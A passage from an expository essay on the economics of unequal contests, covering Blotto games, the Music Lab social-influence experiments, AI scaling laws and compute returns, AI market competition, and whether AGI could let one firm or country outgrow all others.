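where *n* is the number of contests. A holder with 10 against 90 wins its full 5.6% if there are at least eighteen contests, but only 2% if there are ten. With ten contests, the stronger side can bid 10 in eight of them, which puts these out of its rival's reach, and still have 10 left for the other two. With eight contests or fewer, it can bid more than 10 in every one, and the weaker side wins nothing.

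The larger holder therefore has a reason to combine contests and the smaller one to keep them separate. A government that awards one national contract instead of twenty regional ones may shut out a small company, even if the total work is the same.

### When unspent money keeps its value

An army gains nothing by holding soldiers back from a decisive battle, but a company can spend money it doesn't bid on something else. Roberson and Dmitriy Kvasov study a version of the game in which holders keep whatever they don't bid. The larger holder then often spends less than its full budget, because winning more contests would cost more than the prizes are worth.

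Suppose the holders again have 90 and 10, and compete for twenty prizes worth 5 each, 100 in total. The smaller holder spends all 10, but the larger holder spends only about 22, so the smaller holder wins 22% of the prizes, more than twice its share of the resources. It finishes with about 22 and the larger holder with about 145, so its share of their combined resources rises from 10% to 13%. In this version, the larger holder spends all 90 only if the prizes are worth at least 1,620 in total.

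This assumes that the larger holder wants as much as possible for itself and doesn't care what its rival gets. If it cares about their relative position, it may spend more to stop the smaller holder from growing. The original game, in which unspent money has no value, is also a better model of a struggle that matters more to both sides than anything else they could buy.

### The Music Lab experiment

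In the contests so far, rules determine who wins. In a market, people's choices can also influence each other, which makes it hard to tell whether a product succeeded because of its quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this influence in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

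The site attracted 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and each took part in one of two successive experiments. In both experiments, some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, and each person saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so any differences between worlds came from chance and from people's reactions to each other.

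In the first experiment in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Participants who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second.

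Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally and approaches 1 if one song has all the downloads. In the second experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 for participants who chose independently and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the first, where the counts were less prominent, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds.

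Success also became less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by how often people downloaded them when choosing independently, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

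Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international. Inequality was again much higher when people could see the counts. But success was more predictable than before, possibly because these participants listened to twice as many songs and were less likely to miss good ones.

Downloads were free and there was no advertising, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large these effects are in the music industry, where the researchers expect social influence to be stronger. Salganik and Watts argue that bestseller lists and music charts help individuals choose but make markets more unequal and harder to predict. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (Pessa, Flores and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the view that rankings affect which products people notice and which succeed. But nobody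 can rerun the history of a real chart to see which other songs might have become hits.

Unpredictability gives a small band a chance it would not have if quality or money decided everything. But a holder with money can try to manufacture early popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, so quality offers some protection, but a small band may run out of money before then.

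### A contest that happens only once

A 40% chance of the whole prize has the same average value as a certain 40% of it. Christiano's 99% for humanity is also an average over possible outcomes, so by his measure the chance and the certain share are equally good. A group that only wants as many resources as possible may not care which it gets, but a group that mainly wants a safe place for its members to live would much prefer the certain 40%, because the lottery has a 60% chance of leaving it with nothing.

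Repetition reduces the risk of winning nothing. If the holder competes in ten independent lotteries, each for a tenth of the prize, its chance of winning nothing falls from 60% to 0.6%. Lazear and Rosen note that workers whose luck changes from year to year can protect themselves by saving in good years, but a worker's lifetime luck is drawn only once. Contests to write a country's constitution or to control a decisive new weapon may also happen only once. Even when contests repeat, repetition doesn't protect a holder that stakes everything each time, because its first loss leaves it with nothing to stake in the next contest.

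More contests can also hurt a small holder if only the overall winner gets a prize. Duffy and Matros (2015) discuss lottery versions of the Blotto game, including one in which a player has to win a majority of the contests. Suppose two holders spread budgets of 60 and 40 evenly, so that the smaller has a 40% chance in each contest. It wins a majority 35% of the time with three contests, but only about 2% of the time with 101. If each contest had its own prize, more contests would tend to bring the smaller holder's share of the prizes closer to 40%.

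### Specialising in a niche

The weaker side in the Blotto game concentrates its resources on contests it picks at random, because its rival can prepare if it always competes in the same place. A small holder that concentrates on one field to avoid larger rivals may give them that chance. Suppose there are ten contests and a holder with 10 units openly puts everything into one. A rival with 90 can bid 11 there, divide the remaining 79 among the other nine, and win all ten.

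A niche works better when the larger holder has little use for it. Suppose holders keep whatever they don't spend, and a niche is worth 20 to the smaller holder but only 8 to the larger. If the smaller holder has committed 10 to it, the larger would have to spend more than 10 to win something worth 8, so it stays away. In a 2015 paper, Dan Kovenock and Roberson allow for such differences in value and find that the same game can have several equilibria whose payoffs differ, so a holder cannot always work out from the budgets and values alone how well it will do.

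Differences in taste can create niches too. In the Music Lab experiments, an acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half of the 48 songs in six of the eight worlds of mostly young listeners. When Salganik and Watts recruited older listeners, it came fifth and sixth in their two worlds. A musician can do well with an audience like this alone if it is large enough to cover the cost of making the record.

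Specialising suits a holder that wants something specific, such as a community that wants to publish books in its own language. It is less useful to a holder that wants flexible influence, because a niche that nobody else values is hard to trade. A niche that becomes more valuable also becomes more attractive to rivals. Once the niche in the example is worth 30 to the larger holder, a commitment of 10 no longer keeps that holder out.

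## Does twice the computing power bring more than twice the return in AI?

Computing power, or compute, is the largest cost of creating an advanced AI model. A developer that doubles its compute gets models that make only slightly fewer errors, but it may get four times as much work out of them. The effect on its revenue depends on its rivals, because customers may leave a very good model for one that is slightly better.

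### How error falls with compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The more probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They found that if a developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss *L* falls as a power of the compute *C*:

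*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

The formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that enough compute would remove all error, and nobody can predict text perfectly. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

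*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the uncertainty that no model can remove, the second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original researchers' software had stopped before it found the best constants. They recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and re-estimated *E* as 1.82, *a* as 0.348 and *b* as 0.366.

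Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. With the corrected constants, the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 3.3 times as large, trained on about 3.1 times as much text. The table gives the predicted loss at different multiples of the compute DeepMind used to train a model called Chinchilla. The last column converts the loss into a number of equally likely tokens, so 7.2 means the next token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 7.2 tokens.

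| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.054 | 0.237 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.922 | 0.104 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 0 | 6.2 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the loss above the floor, but a smaller share of the total loss each time. The increase from 1 to 10 lowers the total loss by only 2.7%.

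A small fall in loss can matter a great deal. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text. Their losses differ by only about 1% under the corrected formula, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly in a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how useful extra compute is.

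The comparison also shows how much compute a better method can save. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. By the corrected formula, a developer that divided its compute as Chinchilla's developer did could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates the general size of this gain, which grows with the compute budget. A better method can therefore favour large developers even if everyone learns of it at the same time.

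### Newer research on scaling

The finding that loss falls slowly as compute grows has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all the earlier studies it surveys get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a formula without a floor on the loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

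The exact formula is less certain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates to larger amounts of compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula with smaller errors in most tests, though it was hardly better in one of the furthest extrapolations. The lower rows of the table above are therefore rough guesses.

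A larger change is that developers now use compute in ways these formulas leave out. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers to practice problems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models were introduced, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

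This doesn't show that each unit of compute now yields more, because developers also used more compute every year. Reasoning may not explain the whole acceleration, because Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out, although such dates are imprecise.

### Train once, deploy many

An AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a hospital that needs a hundred surgeons has to pay to train each one. Epoch AI argues that this difference gives AI increasing returns to scale, and derives the size of those returns from two assumptions.

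Let *f*(*T*, *I*) be the output of a developer that uses *T* units of compute to train a model and *I* units to run it. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so for a given *T*, output is proportional to *I*.

The second assumption is that developers can trade one use of compute for the other. They can train a small model for longer, for example, so that it matches a large one but costs less to run. They can also save on training and have the model try each problem several times. Suppose that dividing the training compute by any number *x* leaves output unchanged as long as the running compute rises by a factor of *x*^*c*:

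*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*)

Since this holds for every *x*, it holds when *x* equals *T*. The right-hand side then becomes *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*), and by the first assumption this is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. So

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling either running compute or training compute alone doubles output, so doubling both gives four times the output from twice the compute.

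In general, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*), so the scale exponent is 1 + *c*. The table applies this exponent to two holders with 10 and 90 units of compute who each train and run their own models.

| *c* | Output from twice the compute | Small holder's share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 3.6% |
| 1 | 4 times | 1.2% |

### Where the increasing returns stop

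Training a smaller model for longer can reduce the compute needed to run it without increasing its loss, but only up to a point. The compute needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model half of Chinchilla's size needs about half as much. By Chinchilla's corrected formula, this model can reach the same loss with about 26% more training compute, which is worthwhile for a developer with many customers. A model a quarter of the size needs about 4.5 times the training compute, and one an eighth of the size can never reach the same loss, however much text it trains on.

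Other techniques extend the range, but Epoch AI thinks that even combined they usually cover only a few factors of ten. That is enough for its argument, because a developer that doubles *T* and *I* together keeps the ratio between them the same, so the trade only has to work for ratios within some range.

But each task also requires a minimum amount of compute. If output kept growing faster than compute, the compute per token would eventually fall below a single arithmetic operation, which is impossible. At some point, then, more training no longer makes a model noticeably better at a given task or cheaper to run. Beyond that point a developer can only increase output by running more copies, so returns are constant. This point probably comes much sooner for transcribing speech than for scientific research.

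Running more copies may have decreasing returns as well. A thousand copies can translate a thousand documents, but a thousand copies working on one proof may mostly repeat each other's attempts. Epoch AI's first assumption is most plausible for work that divides into many separate tasks.

The result also assumes stable prices. If a developer doubles its computing power and produces four times as much, but the price falls by half, its revenue only doubles, so its financial returns are constant. If the price falls by three-quarters, its revenue doesn't rise. A holder of computing power that uses the output itself, for example to design better chips, loses nothing when the price falls.

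### Using a model that someone else trained

The small holder's 1.2% in the table is for the case where it trains its own model. With *c* equal to 1, each holder does best by spending half of its compute on training. The large holder then produces 45 × 45 = 2,025 units of output, and the small one produces 5 × 5 = 25.

Suppose instead that the small holder can download a model for free and spend all 10 units on running it. If the free model's developer used a tenth as much training compute as the large holder, the small holder's output is 10 × 4.5 = 45, and its share rises to 2.2%. If the developer used half as much, the small holder's output is 225 and its share is exactly 10%. With a model as good as the large holder's, its share is 18%, because the large holder used part of its computing power for training and the small holder used none.

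Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap averaged 8 points on the capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A small holder can therefore avoid most of the disadvantage in training if it can wait four months. Waiting doesn't help if the contest ends sooner, and it depends on developers who may stop publishing their models. Renting access to a closed model removes the delay, but the model's owner sets the price and can refuse customers.

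### How many developers can the market support?

Training is a fixed cost for a company that sells AI, like the fixed costs in manufacturing. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that one model can serve many industries, so its developer can spread the cost across all of them. They also cite estimates that the compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes it toward natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the market or the cost of training will grow faster.

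Korinek and Vipra compare the AI industry with online platforms, many of which began with fierce competition and ended with one or a few dominant companies. Network effects are much weaker for AI models, but people are slow to change suppliers in both industries. Data from users also improves products in both, though it is not the main source of better AI models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a purely theoretical paper, predicts that user data will tip the industry toward monopoly once models learn enough from it relative to how fast it goes out of date. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can instead help companies that have fallen behind, if the benefit of more data shrinks quickly enough.

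AI models now help to write the software for their successors. A developer with better models than its rivals could therefore improve faster and keep widening its lead, unless progress gets harder too quickly.

In November 2024 none of this had produced a monopoly. Sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of all other models a year earlier. In a popular ranking based on users' choices between two answers to the same request, the top model's expected win rate against the fourth-ranked one was only 57.7%. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

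OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output from its GPT-4 series by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition. When buyers see products as nearly identical, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit, which leaves little to pay for training.

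A developer whose model is only slightly better than the others still has this problem. Suppose the best model is worth $22 a month to each customer, the second-best is worth $20, and both cost $5 a month per customer to run. The second developer can lower its price to $5, so the first can charge just under $7 and still win every customer. It gets all the revenue but earns less than $2 a month from each customer. With 100 million customers, that is less than $2.4 billion a year, and training may cost more. Revenue is a rank-order payoff in this case, but profit still depends on how much better the best model is.

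Actual revenue has followed rank less closely than in this example. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models received about 69% of spending on generative AI, including 30% through Microsoft, while Google received 7%. A year later Google's best model was nearly as good, but OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its early start. These figures are too old to show who leads now, but they suggest that customers' habits can keep a seller ahead for some time after its rivals catch up.

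### What training costs and what it buys

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. If spending kept growing at the rate they report, a comparable model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Some developers have done well with much less. The table uses Epoch AI's index scores and its estimates of training compute, which it considers speculative for Grok 4 and GPT-5. The costs are rough and assume chips rented at $2 an hour, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

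| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Rough cost of compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1 | $30 million | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 24 | $700 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3.1 | $90 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 0.28 | $8 million | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 0.46 | $13 million | 150 |

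If the estimates are roughly right, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters, came close to GPT-5 within nine months with a small fraction of its compute. Latecomers can do this because they learn from published research and can train on the answers of more capable models.

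These costs cover only the final training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments can cost far more, so nobody can build a leading AI company for $13 million. Epoch AI gives no compute estimates for the highest-scoring models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and these may have cost much more to train. The table is therefore good evidence that a developer can catch up cheaply, but not that it can take the lead for a similar amount.

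### How long does the best model stay best?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has led for four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, a four-month lag puts open-weight models two or three leaders behind.

Some of these changes were between models from the same company. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. But the leading company has changed too. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's summary of a ranking based on users' votes, lists an OpenAI model first in July 2023 and July 2024, a Google model in July 2025 and an Anthropic model in July 2026.

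The model in first place may also be no better than the one in second. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, but the margin of error for each spans more than ten points. A customer choosing between them would do better to compare their prices or try them on a few tasks.

The rapid changes at the top of the rankings are evidence, at least up to mid-2026, against the worry that a leader's models will help it pull away. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may keep a better one for its own research. Few companies take turns in the lead, too. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

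### Chips, models and applications

The market for top models is best described as a rotating oligopoly, in which a few companies take turns having the best one. Models a few months behind are close to a commodity. Several companies give similar ones away, and anyone with computers can sell access to them, so sellers compete mainly on price and reliability. A winner-take-all market would need a lasting lead, and no developer has had one since GPT-4.

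The market for AI chips is much closer to winner-take-all. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in early 2024. The figure somewhat overstates Nvidia's dominance because it leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a large market share does not prove market power, since a company may have won it by being more efficient. That power depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. Google can use its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft are designing theirs, but a small developer mostly has to take what cloud companies offer.

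High chip prices alone do not give large AI developers more than their share of computing power. If everyone pays twice as much, a developer with 10% of the money can still rent about 10% of the compute. Small developers lose out when large buyers get discounts, or when chips are scarce and the supplier decides who gets them. Government restrictions can have the same effect, as with US limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

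Applications, such as tools for lawyers or programmers, are the easiest layer for a small company to enter. It can rent a model from whichever developer offers the best value, and it gains when their prices fall. Customers made more than 100,000 of their own versions of ChatGPT within about a year of OpenAI allowing it. There is less evidence on who profits from applications, and the answer probably differs between them. A company with specialised data may keep its customers for years, but one that sells a general writing assistant has to compete with Google and Microsoft, which build AI into office software that their customers already use.

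## Could advanced AI let one firm or country outgrow all the others?

No company has ever grown to take over a whole economy, even though large producers have lower costs in many industries. One reason is that large organisations are hard to manage. If AI systems did most of the work that people do now, this limit on growth might weaken, and a firm or country with an early lead might keep growing faster than everyone else.

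### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He argued that using markets is costly because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, and that a firm avoids some of these costs because its managers can tell employees what to do. But managing costs more as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market or leaving it to another firm.

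Suppose each market purchase costs a firm $10 in staff time, and organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm costs $0.1*n*. The firm organises 100 transactions itself and leaves the rest to the market. If better technology halves the cost of management, the firm grows to 200 transactions. But if the same technology also lowers the cost of a market purchase to $2.50, the firm shrinks to 50. Coase made this point about the telephone. It applies equally to AI, which could make a huge company easier to run but could also make it easier to find suppliers and agree on contracts.

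In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson considers a puzzle about these limits. A large firm could buy a small one, let it carry on as before, and intervene only when this would bring a net gain. The combined firm would never do worse than the two separate ones and would sometimes do better, so repeated mergers should end in a single firm that runs everything.

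Williamson answers that people would not keep the promises this arrangement depends on. The new owner promises to let the small firm's managers keep its profits, but the owner controls the accounts and can move profits elsewhere. The managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own, but neglect takes time to show and is hard to prove. The owner also promises to interfere only when it helps and to share the gains honestly, but the managers cannot check whether the owner does so. Larger firms also have more office politics.

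In Taylor's games, a large coalition can always act as several small ones without losing anything. Williamson's argument suggests that a real company often can't, because people behave differently once they are part of it.

Information also gets lost between layers of management. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended. In a firm with 1,000 workers at the bottom, instructions pass through three layers, and 73% of the original intention survives. With a million workers there are six layers, and only 53% survives.

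In *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price looked for such problems in data on 784 large American manufacturers, mainly from 1998. Alienated employees, entrenched managers, weak incentives and distorted communication were all associated with worse performance, and they held back growth more than profits. The largest firms seemed to be slightly above the size at which costs are lowest, whereas Bain had found no systematic evidence of higher costs in very large firms. The newer study compares firms at a single point in time and relies partly on indirect measures such as a company's age, but old companies may grow slowly because demand for their products is growing slowly.

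### A company of AI workers

Many of the costs of size arise because people in an organisation want different things. Employees hide their mistakes, managers compete for promotion, and owners pay auditors to check on both. Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would remove most of these costs if all the workers were copies of an AI that shared the chief executive's aims. The broken promises in Williamson's example would also no longer matter much, since these AI managers would look after the equipment without needing a share of the profits.

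Mergers between monopolies could also remove a kind of waste. Suppose a part costs a monopoly 2 to make, and one customer would pay 12 for it and another 6. If the monopoly has to charge both the same price, it earns 10 by charging 12 and only 8 by charging 6. It therefore charges 12, and the second customer goes without a part worth 4 more than it costs to make. Asking customers what they would pay doesn't help, because they have a reason to give a low figure. If one owner controls the monopoly and both customers, it can supply the part to each of them at cost. Human-run companies gain from this too, but the difficulty of managing a larger company may cancel the gain.

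Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run everything. Some countries might therefore nationalise all their productive resources and put them under an AGI that served a supreme leader or a small group. Countries that refused would have to find some other advantage or fall behind.

### Would size still have disadvantages?

In the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Rohin Shah objected that some inefficiencies of large organizations do not come from conflicting aims. When he worked in large companies, the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, and his own aims were not the problem. Copies of an AI would also have to pass information to each other, though they could probably do it much faster than people.

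Wei Dai answered that the company could run each division as if it were a separate firm and step in only when coordination would help. Williamson thought this arrangement would fail among people, but it seems much more workable among copies with the same aims. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Wei Dai still had some doubt, because Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and Wei Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why.

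Specialised systems might also outperform copies of a single one. The researcher Eric Drexler describes a future in which many AI services each do a particular task. Shah noted that such services would probably have conflicting aims. Wei Dai took this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI, whose copies could specialise and still share its aims. But copies that think alike may miss the same opportunities. A company of identical workers may have fewer methods to compare than a group of competing firms, which try different methods and can imitate whichever works best.

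Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose ten AI systems each run a tenth of an economy, and each has a 1% chance of a flaw that shuts down its part. The chance that all ten fail is negligible if their flaws are independent, but 1% if the systems are copies, because copies share the same flaws. The average loss is the same in both cases, but copies are much more likely to shut down the whole economy at once. Someone who finds a way to deceive one copy can probably deceive the rest.

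Laws may stop companies from merging even if mergers would be efficient, so Shah worried more about governments, which can choose to centralise an economy. Wei Dai expected competition between countries to wear down resistance to centralisation, and recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs. Wei Dai admitted that this example is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah asked what countries were competing for, since inefficient ones don't vanish. Wei Dai replied that inefficient countries would gradually lose their share of resources, and with it their bargaining power.

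Even large savings from centralisation would not concentrate power if every country made them. If all countries have AI of similar quality and each raises its output by half, their shares stay the same. One country increases its share only if it has better AI than the others, or if a larger economy gains proportionally more from the same AI.

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* argues that equal access to AI would not prevent consolidation. In its scenario, every investor asks the same AI for the highest possible return. Some investors get ahead through early luck, and their companies buy into one market after another. Since an AI-run company never becomes too large to manage, the one that grows fastest eventually absorbs the rest.

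For one firm or country to outgrow all the others, returns would have to rise with size, for example because only the largest company can afford the next chip factory. Early luck alone isn't enough, because if every dollar earns the same expected return afterwards, the lucky investors can expect to keep their larger share of wealth but not to increase it. A company that absorbs all the others may also pay with its own stock, in which case many people would own it.

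### Ideas and the size of economies

A whole economy may have increasing returns because of what its people know. This point is central to the economist Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth, which describes ideas as nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. A second bakery needs its own oven but can use the same recipe as the first. The cost of developing an idea is therefore fixed, however many people use it.

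Let *X* be a country's machines, land and workers, and let *A* measure the ideas it can use. In a simple version of the theory, output is

*Y* = *A* × *X*

Doubling *X* alone doubles output, because the country can build a copy of everything it already has. Doubling *A* as well quadruples output. A larger country has more researchers, and if its ideas therefore grow in proportion to its resources, its output grows with the square of its resources.

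This is a scale exponent of 2, so if two isolated countries have resources of 90 and 10, the small one produces only 1.2% of the total. Its share rises to 6% if half of each country's ideas reach the other, and to 10%, proportional to its resources, if all of them do. Shared ideas help a small country in the same way that a connection to a larger network helps a small network.

Technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from those who develop them to others, is probably the main reason the largest countries have not pulled away. Engineers read foreign research, firms buy foreign machines, and students return home from foreign universities. Because a country can use ideas from elsewhere, having many people to think of new ones matters less. Switzerland and Singapore are among the richest countries per person despite their small populations, while India, which has the world's largest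 population, is much poorer.

Prehistory provides a rough test of what happens without diffusion. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer pointed out that rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut several regions off from each other for about 10,000 years. By 1500 the largest, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. Romer's theory would predict this order, but it is weak evidence because there were only a few regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

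### Growth that keeps accelerating

Tom Davidson considers these effects of size together with AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he presents as speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks AGI could make the growth rate rise as economies get larger, which he calls superexponential growth.

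Today, a country can turn its output into more machines but not directly into more workers, so eventually there are too few people to operate the extra machines. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can also turn its output into more labour. An economy with twice the output can then add twice as many machines and twice as much labour to use them, including AI researchers. These researchers' new ideas raise output further, so the economy grows faster and faster.

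Davidson illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets the speed of growth. At every moment the economy grows at a rate of *k* times its current output, so an economy nine times as large grows nine times as fast. The table follows two economies that start at 9 and 1, with *k* equal to 0.1.

| Time | Large economy | Small economy | Small economy's share |
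|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 1.05 | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 47.4 | 1.10 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 90 | 1.11 | 1.2% |
| 1.1 | 900 | 1.12 | 0.12% |

The formula makes the large economy's output infinite soon after the table's last row, so it must fail before then. How much of its share the small economy loses depends on how long growth accelerates before reaching physical limits.

In a less extreme example, one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year, so the smaller is about 14 years behind. Suppose growth then accelerates along the same path in both, and the smaller stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, the larger is seven doublings ahead, so it is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks AI systems and factories might eventually double in weeks.

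He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. One reason for doubt is that tasks AI can't speed up may limit total output. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, output could rise at most tenfold. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as productivity in the slow tasks improved.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

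The formula treats each country as growing alone, but countries that trade help each other grow, so Davidson uses the trading bloc as the unit. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could keep trading with each other, and with 75% of output they would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. It can then keep trading but refuse any deal that would let the others keep up.

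Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share above half of world output. He notes that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73%. The same increase would take China from 20% to 67%. Britain's example is weak evidence for such a large change, because its rise took four centuries and brought it to only 8% of world output.

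An alliance might not need to grow at all to outproduce the rest of the world. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of the world's output, but they would fall below half if Canada alone left.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced lithography machines before it could make more of the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if economies were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover what it had lost. It could also separate from the others gradually, so that its output grew more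 slowly but never fell.

But one side might lose proportionally more than the other. Suppose the United States produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world produces 40. If the break cuts American output to a third and everyone else's to half, both sides end up with 20, and the United States no longer produces the majority. The side with more of the scarce suppliers may therefore be in a stronger position than its share of output suggests.

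### Could the leader stop others from copying?

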